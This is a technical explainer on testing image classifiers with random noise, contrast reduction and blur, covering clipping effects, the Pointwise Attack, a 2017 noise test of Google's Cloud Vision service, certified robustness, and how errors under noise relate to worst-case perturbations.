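Clipping often makes the change to a very dark or very bright pixel smaller than the noise drawn for that pixel, and the average change is no longer zero.

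Take a black pixel, with value 0, and Gaussian noise. Half of the draws are negative, and clipping turns all of these into no change. The positive half average about 0.8σ. The overall average is therefore 0.4σ, or exactly σ/√(2π), so black areas become lighter. Matched uniform noise gives a similar shift of w/4, or 0.43σ. White areas darken by the same amounts. The effect fades quickly away from the limits, as these values for σ = 0.1 show:

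| Original value | Average value after noise and clipping | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.040 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Clipping shrinks the noise most on images like MNIST digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 length of 2.8 on such a digit before clipping and about 2.0 afterwards. On a photograph, the loss depends on how much of the scene is in deep shadow or overexposed, so the same σ changes some photographs less than others.

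The shift in brightness probably matters more than you would expect from its small size, because it goes in the same direction on every black pixel, so averaging does not remove it. Over a black patch of 5 × 5 pixels, the random part of the clipped noise averages out to about 0.12σ, while the shift is still 0.4σ. Most image classifiers pool information over small areas, so they receive a systematically greyer background.

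Strong noise thus also reduces contrast. With σ = 0.5, black pixels average 0.195 and white ones 0.805, so the average difference between them falls from 1 to 0.61. As σ grows without limit, each value ends up at 0 or 1 with equal probability and the picture disappears. When very strong noise changes a prediction, the lost contrast may therefore contribute as much as the grain.

### Making the noise the right size after clipping

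A tester who wants noise of an exact L2 length on every image has to compensate for clipping. Scaling the noise up helps, but it also pushes more values past the limits, so the required scale isn't obvious. A binary search can find it, but *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives an exact method that needs no search.

In their notation x is the image, δ the noise pattern and ε the desired length. The task is to find the scale η for which

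‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖ = ε.

Each value has a certain amount of room, sᵢ, before it hits the limit in the direction of its noise. With limits of 0 and 1, the room is 1 − xᵢ if the noise is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. The squared change to the value is then η²δᵢ² until it hits the limit, and sᵢ² from there on. Plotted against η², it is a straight line that rises and then goes flat. The total squared change is the sum of these lines, so it consists of straight pieces as well, and a program can work through the pieces in order:

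1. Compute the room sᵢ for every value.
2. Compute the value of η² at which each one hits its limit, sᵢ²/δᵢ², and sort these breakpoints from smallest to largest.
3. For each piece between two breakpoints, add up δᵢ² over the values that have not yet hit their limits. This sum is the slope of the piece.
4. Starting at zero, use the slopes to compute the total squared change at each breakpoint.
5. Find the first breakpoint where the total is at least ε², move back along the straight piece to the point where it equals ε², and take the square root of η² there.

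For example, if three grey pixels have the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), adding the noise pattern (−0.1, 0.2, 0.2) unscaled would push the third pixel to 1.1. The pattern has the desired length of 0.3, but clipping the third pixel to 1 cuts its change from 0.2 to 0.1 and reduces the total length to 0.245.

The room is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the pixels hit their limits at η² = 4, 6.25 and 0.25. In order of η², the pieces are:

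| Range of η² | Pixels still moving | Slope | Total squared change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | all | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| 0.25 to 4 | first and second | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 4 to 6.25 | second | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The total reaches the target of 0.3² = 0.09 on the middle piece. At the end of that piece, η² is 4 and the total is 0.21, so working backward gives η² = 4 − (0.21 − 0.09)/0.05 = 1.6, and η is about 1.26. The changes are then −0.126, 0.253 and 0.1, and their length is 0.3 as required.

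The table also shows that the total squared change stops growing at 0.30, once all three pixels have reached black or white. Scaling this pattern therefore can't move the image farther than √0.30, or about 0.55, so no scale gives a length of 0.6.

Rauber and Bethge write that the 2017 noise attacks used a binary search over the scale of the noise to deal with clipping. This seems to conflict with Foolbox's early documentation, which describes raising the noise gradually through 1,000 levels until the classifier makes a mistake. Such a search can measure the distance of its final image directly, so it doesn't need to correct the noise's length for clipping. The correction became useful when Foolbox 3 began to set the size of its noise in advance.

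For L2 distance, Foolbox 3 has ordinary noise attacks, which set the length of the noise before clipping, and clipping-aware ones, which set it afterwards. On an MNIST digit, an ordinary attack with a nominal length of 10 changes the image by only about 7. The clipping-aware attack is therefore better for comparing images, but its noise is still asymmetric. It has to scale the pattern up, by a factor of about 1.4 on a black-and-white digit at low strengths, which increases the lightening of black areas by the same factor.

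### Salt-and-pepper noise

Salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, has a density p instead of a width. It turns a pixel black with probability p/2 and white with probability p/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged:

x′ᵢ = 0 with probability p/2, xᵢ with probability 1 − p, and 1 with probability p/2.

The salt-and-pepper module in Baidu's Perceptron library applies this formula as follows:

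1. Draw one random number u between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and use it for all three colour channels.
2. If u < p/2, subtract the full range from the pixel. If u ≥ 1 − p/2, add the full range. Otherwise leave the pixel alone.
3. Clip the image, which makes the altered pixels exactly black or white.
4. If the result is no closer to the original than the best image found so far, skip it. Otherwise ask the classifier for a label.
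5. If the label is still correct, raise p and start again with new random numbers.

The module tries up to 10,000 densities, but never more than the image has pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so each step selects one more pixel on average, though the actual number varies from draw to draw. At a density of p = 0.1, the noise selects about 78 pixels of a digit, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a slightly higher density can easily produce a slightly smaller change. On a 224 × 224 image, it selects about 5,018 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 67, so p is a much more precise measure of the corruption there.

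The design includes ten repeats because of this randomness. After the prediction changes at density p, the next repeat searches only up to 1.2p, with the same number of steps spread over the shorter interval. The extra 20% leaves room for a draw that has a higher density but alters the image less. The module keeps the closest misclassified image from all the repeats, so more repeats lower the threshold, as they do for other noise. However, the default settings end the whole procedure the first time the prediction changes, so the 1.2p limit is never used. A user has to turn off early stopping to get the search that the code's comments describe.

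Salt-and-pepper noise changes fewer pixels than it selects, because pepper has no effect on a black pixel, nor salt on a white one. On a purely black-and-white image, about half of the selected pixels stay the same. At a density of p = 0.2, the noise selects about 157 pixels of an MNIST digit but changes only about 78, which is the L0 distance.

The L2 distance produced by salt-and-pepper noise depends on the image's pixel values. A selected mid-grey pixel always changes by 0.5, while a selected black or white pixel changes by 1 half of the time. At a noise density of p, the expected mean squared distance is therefore p/4 for a mid-grey image and p/2 for a black-and-white one. Salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 10% is equivalent in L2 distance to unclipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.16 on the grey image and σ = 0.22 on the black-and-white one.

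Colour also makes the density ambiguous. If the software draws a separate random number for each colour channel, the specks are brightly coloured instead of black and white, and there are more of them. At p = 0.1, the software then selects at least one channel in 27% of pixels, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Foolbox 3 has a setting for this and by default applies the same noise to all channels.

### The Pointwise Attack removes the noise that isn't needed

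When salt-and-pepper noise changes a prediction, most of the altered pixels usually contribute little to the change. The Pointwise Attack of Schott and colleagues removes this unnecessary noise. Starting from the misclassified noisy image, it restores one altered pixel to its original value and checks the classifier's label. It keeps the restored pixel if the label is still wrong and otherwise puts the noise back. It passes through the altered pixels repeatedly until restoring any remaining one would bring back the correct label.

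Which pixels stay altered depends on the order in which the attack tries to restore them. Suppose that noise has altered pixels A, B and C, and that the classifier errs if C is altered or if A and B both are. An attack that starts with A can restore both A and B, because C alone keeps the label wrong, and it ends with one altered pixel. An attack that starts with C can restore it, because A and B together keep the label wrong, but must then leave both of those altered. In either case, restoring another pixel would correct the label, but only the first result is the smallest possible. Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times per image, which gives it several chances to start from a favourable noise pattern.

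The Foolbox implementation works on individual values rather than whole pixels and uses a binary search between the altered and the original value. Huawei's library has a similar version. According to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack*, the attack first keeps the number of changed pixels low, then uses binary search to bring those pixels as close to their original values as possible. The second stage lowers the L2 distance but not the L0 distance, since a pixel moved only partway back still counts as changed.

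On a plain MNIST network, the Pointwise Attack reduced the median number of altered pixels from 44 with salt-and-pepper noise to 9. But the result no longer measures noise tolerance, because the attack used the classifier's predictions to choose which altered pixels to keep. The remaining change is fitted to that classifier, and random noise would be very unlikely to produce it. The attack also needs a query for every altered pixel on each pass, which comes to thousands of queries for an ordinary photograph.

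### Google's Cloud Vision service in 2017

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) also used salt-and-pepper noise in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, an early test of a commercial service. The Google service returns a list of labels for an uploaded picture, each with a confidence score, and also detects faces and reads text. The researchers had no access to the model, its training data or the full list of possible labels. They ran their tests on the service's public demonstration page on 7 April 2017.

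They used a coarse linear search, starting at a noise density of 5% and raising it in steps of 5 percentage points until the service failed. For ordinary photographs, failure meant that the labels were completely different from those for the original. This criterion is stricter than a flip, because a new top label does not count as failure if a related label remains in the list. For portraits, failure meant that the service no longer detected a face.

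The service failed at an average noise density of 14.25% on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and 23.8% on 40 portraits. By 35%, it had failed on all the ImageNet photographs. It gave a picture of a teapot the top label "Biology" at 10% and labelled an airplane "Bird" at 20%. At 35%, it found no text in a picture whose words were still easy to read. Hosseini and colleagues report similar results for Gaussian noise but give no figures.

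Because the grid was coarse, each threshold is rounded up to the next multiple of 5%. If the labels stayed wrong once they had failed, the average density at which they first failed lay between 9.25% and 14.25%. The noise was also substantial. At a density of 14.25%, the root-mean-square change is between 19% and 27% of the pixel range, depending on how much of the picture is close to black or white. The authors' formula gives each colour channel its own index, and if they drew the channels independently, the noise hit at least one channel in about 37% of pixels. They state that people would still recognise the pictures, and their examples support this, but they did not test it on human observers.

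Filtering the noisy pictures before uploading them led the service to return mostly the same labels as for the originals in every case. The tests used a weighted average of neighbouring pixels for salt-and-pepper noise and a low-pass filter, which smooths out fine grain, for Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise is unusually easy to remove because an isolated black or white speck stands out from its neighbours. A noisy picture of a gazelle had been labelled "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". After filtering, all eight original labels came back, with confidence scores within one percentage point of their earlier values. The threshold for a commercial service therefore depends on the whole system, including any filtering or resizing before the picture reaches the network, and an operator could raise it a great deal without retraining the classifier.

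The figures describe the service on one day in 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described it as more robust to altered inputs than before, although rotating a picture could still change its labels. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites the experiment as showing failure at "as little as 10% noise", which is true of some pictures but below the average needed. It also points out that such services change without adequate notice to developers. Anyone who needs a current threshold has to run the search again and record the date.

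## Contrast reduction and Gaussian blur

Contrast reduction and Gaussian blur involve no random numbers. Applying either one to the same image at the same strength always gives the same corrupted copy, so the tester needs to try each strength only once per image.

Contrast reduction mixes the image x with a uniform mid-grey image m, giving x(ε) = (1 − ε)x + εm. Every value of m is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. At ε = 0.5, black becomes 0.25 and white becomes 0.75, so the difference between them halves. The mixed values always stay between 0 and 1, so this test needs no clipping.

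The L2 distance follows directly from the formula. Since x(ε) − x = ε(m − x),

‖x(ε) − x‖ = ε‖m − x‖,

which is exactly ε times the distance from the original image to grey. Suppose that the values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph differ from mid-grey by 0.25 on average (root mean square). The photograph has 150,528 values, so its distance from grey is 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97. Halving the contrast moves it by about 48.5, yet a person still recognises the picture easily.

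The probe also changes brightness, because it fades every picture towards mid-grey (0.5) rather than towards the picture's own average. A night scene whose pixel values have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has a mean squared difference from mid-grey of 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.145, and 84% of that comes from the gap between the mean and mid-grey. At ε = 0.5 the mean rises from 0.15 to 0.325, so a changed prediction may be due to the brightening as much as to the lost contrast. Foolbox 3 lets the user choose another target between black and white, and setting it to the picture's own mean would largely separate the two effects.

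### L2 distance cannot rank different corruptions

The same photograph, 97 away from grey, shows how little an L2 distance reveals about the damage to a picture:

| Change | L2 distance | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduced by 20% | 19 | everything, slightly duller |
| Blur that removes fine detail with a root-mean-square size of 0.05 | 19 | outlines without texture |
| Contrast halved | 48.5 | everything, much duller |
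| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.125 before clipping | 48.5 | the picture under visible grain |
| Contrast removed entirely | 97 | nothing |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 before clipping | 97 | the picture under heavy grain |

Suppose a classifier's prediction on this photograph flips at an L2 distance of 19 under blur and 48.5 under contrast reduction. These distances don't show that the classifier is more robust to low contrast, because the blur has destroyed information that the classifier may need, while halving the contrast has kept all of it. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) make the related point in *TSS* that changes such as contrast and rotation typically produce larger distances than ordinary adversarial attacks but preserve what the picture shows.

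Contrast distances are hard to compare even between photographs. If a foggy scene differs from grey by only 0.1, reducing its contrast can change it by a distance of at most 39, however robust the classifier is. The strength ε is therefore a better unit for contrast, and the blur width for blur. These units can be used to rank classifiers on the same corruption, but not to rank one corruption against another.

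### The last few per cent of contrast

At ε = 1, contrast reduction turns every photograph into the same grey rectangle. A linear search that goes all the way to ε = 1, as Baidu's does by default, can therefore fail only on images whose correct label is the one the classifier gives to grey. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is at most 0.1% of the images. Because almost every image has a finite contrast threshold, weakness should be judged by how far below 1 the threshold lies, not by whether one exists.

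Thresholds close to 1 also depend on how pixel values are stored. Baidu's search keeps decimal values, but most image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. At 1% contrast, a grey level v becomes 126.225 + 0.01v, which ranges from 126.2 to 128.8. Rounding leaves at most four levels, 126 to 129, and only two if the original values lie near the middle of the range. Dropping the fraction instead of rounding leaves at most three.

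At 0.1% contrast, rounding turns every value darker than mid-grey into 127 and every lighter one into 128. The saved image has only these two tones, and the difference between them is larger than the whole range of values before rounding. A changed prediction found at this strength may therefore disappear when the tester saves the image and loads it again. Anyone testing a service that accepts only image files should round pixel values during the search.

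Some classifiers cancel the probe altogether. Suppose that the software first subtracts the image's own mean μ from each value and divides by the image's own standard deviation s. After contrast reduction the mean is (1 − ε)μ + 0.5ε and the standard deviation is (1 − ε)s, so the network receives

[(1 − ε)x + 0.5ε − (1 − ε)μ − 0.5ε] / [(1 − ε)s] = (x − μ)/s.

If the preprocessing standardizes each image using that image's own mean and standard deviation, the network receives the same input at every contrast reduction strength below 1. The label cannot change until rounding errors, or the small constant added to avoid division by zero, start to matter. The resulting threshold of nearly 1 is correct for the whole system, but it reflects the preprocessing and gives no information about the network. This does not happen with the more common practice of using a fixed mean and standard deviation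 computed from the training set.

### What Gaussian blur removes

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A pixel k columns and l rows away gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(k² + l²)/2σ²),

and the software scales the weights so that they sum to 1, which preserves the overall brightness. Here σ is the width of the blur in pixels. With σ = 1, the weights along a row are about 0.40 for the pixel itself, 0.24 for each neighbour and 0.05 for the next pixel on either side. A white line one pixel wide on a black background therefore fades to 0.40 and spreads sideways. The software blurs red, green and blue separately, so the colours do not mix with one another.

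Another way to describe blur is by the size of the detail it removes. A pattern of smooth stripes that repeats every T pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/T²) of its contrast. For σ = 2:

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast kept |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.7% |
| 8 pixels | 29% |
| 16 pixels | 73% |
| 32 pixels | 93% |

Gaussian blur removes fine patterns, or high spatial frequencies, first, so fur and small print disappear while the outline of the animal or the page remains. Contrast reduction weakens all patterns equally, so a classifier that relies on texture can do well on the contrast test and badly on the blur test. An out-of-focus lens spreads light differently from a Gaussian, so the blur's standard deviation, σ, is only a rough guide to focus errors.

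### Units, edges and resizing

Baidu's blur module multiplies ε by the image's longer side to get the blur width σ, so ε = 0.01 means σ = 2.24 pixels on a 224-pixel image but 0.32 pixels on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. The default grid takes 10,000 steps to reach ε = 0.2, although the module's documentation describes values up to 1. On a 224-pixel image, the first step gives σ = 0.0045 pixels. SciPy, which does the filtering, normally ignores pixels more than about 4σ away, so the first 27 steps return the original image unchanged.

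A grid of 1,000 evenly spaced steps over the full range from 0 to 1 is too coarse at the small blur widths where the finest detail disappears. The first width is 0.224 pixels, at which each neighbour gets a weight below 0.005% and the blur is invisible. The centre pixel keeps 74% of the weight at the second step and 35% at the third. Only four of the thousand widths are below one pixel. It is better to space the widths evenly on a logarithmic scale, or to use small steps up to a few pixels and larger ones after that.

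Unlike full contrast reduction, which turns every picture into the same grey rectangle, an extremely wide blur turns each picture into its own average colour. Baidu's default grid stops far short of that much blur. At ε = 0.2, the broadest variation from one side of the picture to the other keeps 82% of its contrast, if the software reflects the image at its edges. A bright sky over dark ground would still be visible, which may be enough for a classifier to predict some labels correctly.

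Near the edge of an image, part of the averaging window falls outside the image, so the software has to fill in the missing pixels. If it fills them with black, a white wall at the edge darkens to about half its brightness. For σ = 10 on a 224-pixel image, the area within 10 pixels of the edge is 17% of the picture, so a changed prediction might be due to the dark frame. Reflecting the image at its edges avoids this. SciPy does this by default, and Baidu's code keeps the default. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) also uses reflection, to stand in for the part of the scene outside the photograph.

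Contrast reduction gives the same result, apart from rounding, whether the tester applies it before or after resizing a photograph. The order makes a large difference to blur, because shrinking a photograph also shrinks the blur width. Going from 896 to 224 pixels divides the width by four, so σ = 4 before shrinking becomes about 1 afterwards. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* blurs each photograph at its own size and, to imitate changes in focal length, does not scale the blur to match. For a classifier that accepts only one input size, a width measured after resizing is easier to interpret.

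### Guarantees for a smoothed classifier

Contrast reduction and blur each depend on a single number, their strength, so it is sometimes possible to prove that no strength in a given range changes the predicted label. Such a proof also covers the strengths that a search would skip.

Li and colleagues do this with transformation-specific smoothing, which builds a new classifier around an existing network. For blur it works as follows:

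1. Blur the image by a random amount and record the network's label. Repeat this 100,000 times.
2. Take the most frequent label as the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Compute a lower limit p on how often random blur produces that label, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high.
4. Work out from p how much extra blur could not have changed the answer.

The last step works because the squared widths of successive Gaussian blurs add up. Blurring with width 3 and then width 4 is the same as blurring once with width 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. Li and colleagues therefore measure blur by its squared width, α = σ². If someone has already blurred the image by α, the random blur starts from α instead of 0, and nothing else changes.

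Suppose that the random squared width follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. Moving the starting point to α multiplies the probability density at any total blur by at most e^(α/μ). All the other labels together had a probability of at most 1 − p, so they now have at most (1 − p)e^(α/μ). The original label keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which means

α < μ × ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

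The mean μ has to suit the range. Li and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs for every blur up to α = 36, or σ = 6 pixels. The second column below applies the formula to that limit:

| Mean squared width μ | Share of random blurs that must give the label | Accuracy without added blur | Correct label guaranteed up to σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
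| 20 | 91.7% | 53.2% | 48.4% |

An ordinary network was right on 74.4% of the original photographs, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points at the best setting. But the smoothed classifier is far more robust to blur. When Li and colleagues searched the same range for blurs that cause errors in the ordinary network, it stayed correct on only 8.2% of the photographs.

The correct label is guaranteed for 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images under Gaussian blur up to σ = 4, and for 90.6% of MNIST digits up to σ = 6. The MNIST result is surprising because the images are only 28 pixels wide. After a blur of σ = 6, stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep less than 0.1% of their contrast, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file. The network presumably relies on the coarsest pattern of light and dark, and perhaps also on faint differences that would disappear if pixel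 values were rounded to whole grey levels.

Li and colleagues consider every contrast change of the form (1 + c)x + b, where c and b each lie between −0.4 and 0.4. The contrast probe sets c = −ε and b = ε/2, which traces a line inside this square of (c, b) values for strengths up to ε = 0.4. The smoothed classifier keeps the correct label throughout the square for 61.4% of the ImageNet photographs. The share for the probe's line alone must be at least as high, because the square contains that line along with much harsher combinations.

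These guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier. The network inside it, which Li and colleagues also trained on randomly transformed images, may still change its prediction within the certified range when given a single blurred copy. Certification is slow, taking roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

*GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to blurs that, unlike Gaussian blur, do not produce another blur of the same type when applied twice. It gives the first non-zero guarantees for defocus, zoom and rotational blur, although these cover fewer images than its guarantees for Gaussian blur. On CIFAR-10, its Gaussian blur guarantees cover 67.4% of images, close to the 63.6% of Li and colleagues.

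### Guarantees for an ordinary network

If a corruption can produce only a limited number of images, a tester can check them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does this for filters that replace each pixel with the average, median, minimum or maximum of a square around it. The square's side is a whole number of pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide allows only 223 sizes of square larger than a single pixel.

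The same idea would work for contrast reduction with rounded pixel values. On the way to mid-grey, the 256 possible grey levels take about 16,000 steps of one in total. The path therefore contains at most about 16,000 different images, whatever the size of the photograph, and checking each would show exactly where the first flip occurs. That would take only 16 times as many queries as Foolbox's default linear search can use.

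With decimal values there are too many images to check, and a proof has to deal with intervals of strengths. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, do this for box blur, which gives equal weight to every pixel in a small square. They mix the original image with its fully blurred copy:

x(z) = (1 − z)x + z × blurred(x), for z between 0 and 1.

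The blur formula has the same form as the contrast formula, with the blurred copy in place of grey. Brückner and Lomuscio encode it as an extra layer in front of the network, whose only input is the blur strength z. A verification program then calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes for a whole interval of z. If the bound is positive, no strength in the interval can change the prediction. Otherwise, the program can split the interval and try again.

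A toy example shows why splitting the interval helps. Suppose the lead is max(0, z) + max(0, 1 − z) − 0.4, which equals 0.6 for every z from 0 to 1. A simple program bounds each term separately. Over the whole interval, either term can be as low as 0, so the program's lower bound is −0.4, which is too low to show that the lead stays positive. For z between 0 and 0.5, the second term is at least 0.5, so the bound rises to 0.1. The same bound holds for z between 0.5 and 1 by symmetry, so the lead is positive over the whole interval.

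Brückner and Lomuscio tested 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters. These are the numbers of images for which they proved that no strength up to the limit changes the label:

| Size of square | z up to 0.2 | z up to 0.6 | z up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 46 | 43 | 32 |
| 5 × 5 | 46 | 35 | 22 |
| 7 × 7 | 46 | 38 | 14 |
| 9 × 9 | 46 | 37 | 10 |

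For each of the other images, the program found a blur that changed the label, and no calculation ran out of time. The table is therefore an exact count for these 50 images. An earlier method, which let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and lightest values around it, proved nothing about any of them, even with the smallest square.

Such proofs also make binary search reliable, even if the correct label returns at a higher strength. If there is a flip between 0 and z, every longer interval that starts at 0 also contains it. A tester can therefore halve the range repeatedly to narrow down the strength of the first flip between a proven lower bound and a known flip, provided that the program can determine whether each interval it tests contains a flip.

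The method does not cover the Gaussian blur probe, because z sets the mix of a sharp image and a blurred one, not the width of the blur. At z = 0.5 the two are mixed equally, so at least some of the finest detail survives. Widening a Gaussian blur moves the image along a curve, which is harder to encode. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, had a similar difficulty with the manufacturer's blur formula and trained a small neural network to approximate it. The proof then holds for the approximation, whose error is, according to the study, negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

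Results from 2026 cover more networks and more kinds of blur. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies the mixing approach to motion blur, which averages pixels along a line. It tested 540 combinations of network, image and blur at each of three strength limits, with 30 seconds for each combination. It proved that the label could not change in 523 combinations for strengths up to 0.1, 374 for strengths up to 0.5 and 202 for strengths up to 1. For strengths up to 1, it also found label changes in 294 combinations and left 44 undecided.

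In a second paper, *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, the same four researchers (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) no longer fix the shape of the blur. They let every weight in the averaging window vary separately and add up to 0.04 of noise to each pixel. For horizontal motion blur with a fixed shape, one verification program had proved 169 of 300 cases safe and found label changes in 73. With free weights and noise, it proved only 50 safe and found label changes in 206.

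This drop is consistent with the earlier proofs, which covered a much smaller set of images. The free weights need not sum to 1, so they can brighten the picture as well as blur it. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* warns that varying the weights in this way can produce spurious counterexamples. Because the program chooses both the weights and the noise to make a particular network fail, the result is closer to a worst-case perturbation than to a blur.

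## Random noise compared with worst-case perturbations

Random noise that flips a prediction is usually much larger than the smallest change that would flip it, because most of the noise points in directions that have no effect on the label. How much larger it has to be depends on the number of pixel values and the shape of the decision boundary.

### The flip probability for a flat boundary

Suppose a classifier with two labels computes w·x + b from an image x and picks the label by its sign. The decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance r = |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from x. Let u be the unit vector pointing from x straight towards the boundary.

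Now add Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ to each of the d pixel values. The label flips if the noise carries the image at least r in the direction u, which means

u₁δ₁ + u₂δ₂ + … + u_dδ_d > r.

The left side is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is 0 and its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. The flip probability is therefore Φ(−r/σ), which does not depend on d.

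The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, so the length is about σ√d. Larger images therefore receive longer noise patterns, but these are no more likely to flip the label.

Reading the formula backwards gives the distance to the boundary from the failure rate μ, the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong:

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a failure rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is only 0.23 away. The noise is much longer than that on any real image:

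| Image | Pixel values d | Length of the noise | Length divided by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three grey pixels | 3 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 2.8 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 39 | 167 |

On the large photograph, a classifier that withstands 99% of noise patterns of length 39 still fails under a well-chosen change of length 0.23.

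### The √d rule when the boundary is curved

Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) work out how far the relation for flat boundaries still holds for these networks. They pick m directions at random and look for the smallest perturbation combining those directions that changes the prediction. With m = 1, they search along a single random line, much like a noise probe with a fixed draw, except that they can go both ways along it. With m = d, the number of input dimensions, they search for the worst-case perturbation.

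For a flat boundary, the smallest perturbation in the random subspace that changes the prediction has length about r√(d/m). A subspace spanned by m random directions captures, on average, a fraction m/d of the squared length of u, so the part of u in the subspace has length about √(m/d). Reaching the boundary within the subspace therefore requires moving about √(d/m) times as far as r.

Under the theorem, the distance lies between √ζ₁ · r√(d/m) and √ζ₂ · r√(d/m) with probability greater than 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. Here L is the number of classes, δ is a small probability that the user chooses, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and δ. At δ = 0.05, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, so the estimate is tight. At m = 1 they are about 0.1 and 1,090, so the range is much wider, from about 0.3 to 33 times r√d. With ten classes, however, δ = 0.05 gives no guarantee, because 2 × 11 × 0.05 is more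 than 1.

For two classes separated by a flat boundary, the prediction changes along a random line at a distance of r√d/|z|, where r is the shortest distance from the image to the boundary, d is the number of input dimensions, and z is close to a standard normal variable when d is large. The median distance is then about 1.5r√d. 90% of lines give a distance between 0.5 and 16 times r√d, so a single noise pattern is a very unreliable guide to r even in this simplest case.

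For curved boundaries, the theorem adds a condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary between two classes. They require

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/d),

and the bounds then widen by factors of 0.875 and 1.45. The condition covers only boundaries between pairs of classes that are near enough to matter, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

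The ratio m/d comes from the distance the search travels sideways. A boundary that curves with radius R departs from its flat approximation by about s²/(2R) after a sideways distance s. Here s is about r√(d/m), so the departure is about r²d/(2Rm), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/(2m).

For pure noise on a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the condition at δ = 0.05 requires a radius of about 800 million times r. No one has shown that real networks meet this condition. The theorem is therefore far more informative about moderately large subspaces than about a single noise pattern.

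Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet, using 1,000 random images for each. When the perturbation is restricted to a random subspace with one hundredth as many directions as the image has pixel values, the predicted distance is 10 times the worst-case distance r. The measured averages were 4% to 10% above this prediction. The smallest subspaces in this comparison had about 8 directions on MNIST and about 1,500 on ImageNet-sized images, so it did not include pure noise (m = 1). For pure noise, the paper shows only one picture, a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "Artichoke" once the noise is plainly visible.

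The results for subspaces mean that an adversary who controls only a small random share of the noise can still change a label with a very small perturbation. In another demonstration, the permitted changes were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions. The space of these combinations had only 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, yet an invisible combination changed the label to "Pineapple".

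### Do errors in noise and nearby errors have one source?

Ford and colleagues used the flat-boundary formula to argue that worst-case perturbations are unsurprising, because they expose the same errors that classifiers make on a small share of noisy images. If 1% of an image's noisy copies fall in the region of wrong labels, the edge of that region has to be close to the original image, unless the region has a peculiar shape. Researchers had expected the errors on noisy images, but many were surprised that a classifier with excellent test accuracy could fail on an image almost identical to one it got right.

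To test this, they found the σ at which each test image had a failure rate of 1%, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. This attack takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's loss, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted distance. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the line r = 2.33σ. The largest deviation came from a network with adversarial training, in which an attack finds worst-case perturbations for the network to train on. Its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

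One of their illustrations shows how far the formula's prediction can be from the nearest error on a single image. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, fairly close to the prediction, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Each wrong class has its own boundary, so the failure rate for one class does not predict the distance to the nearest error of any class.

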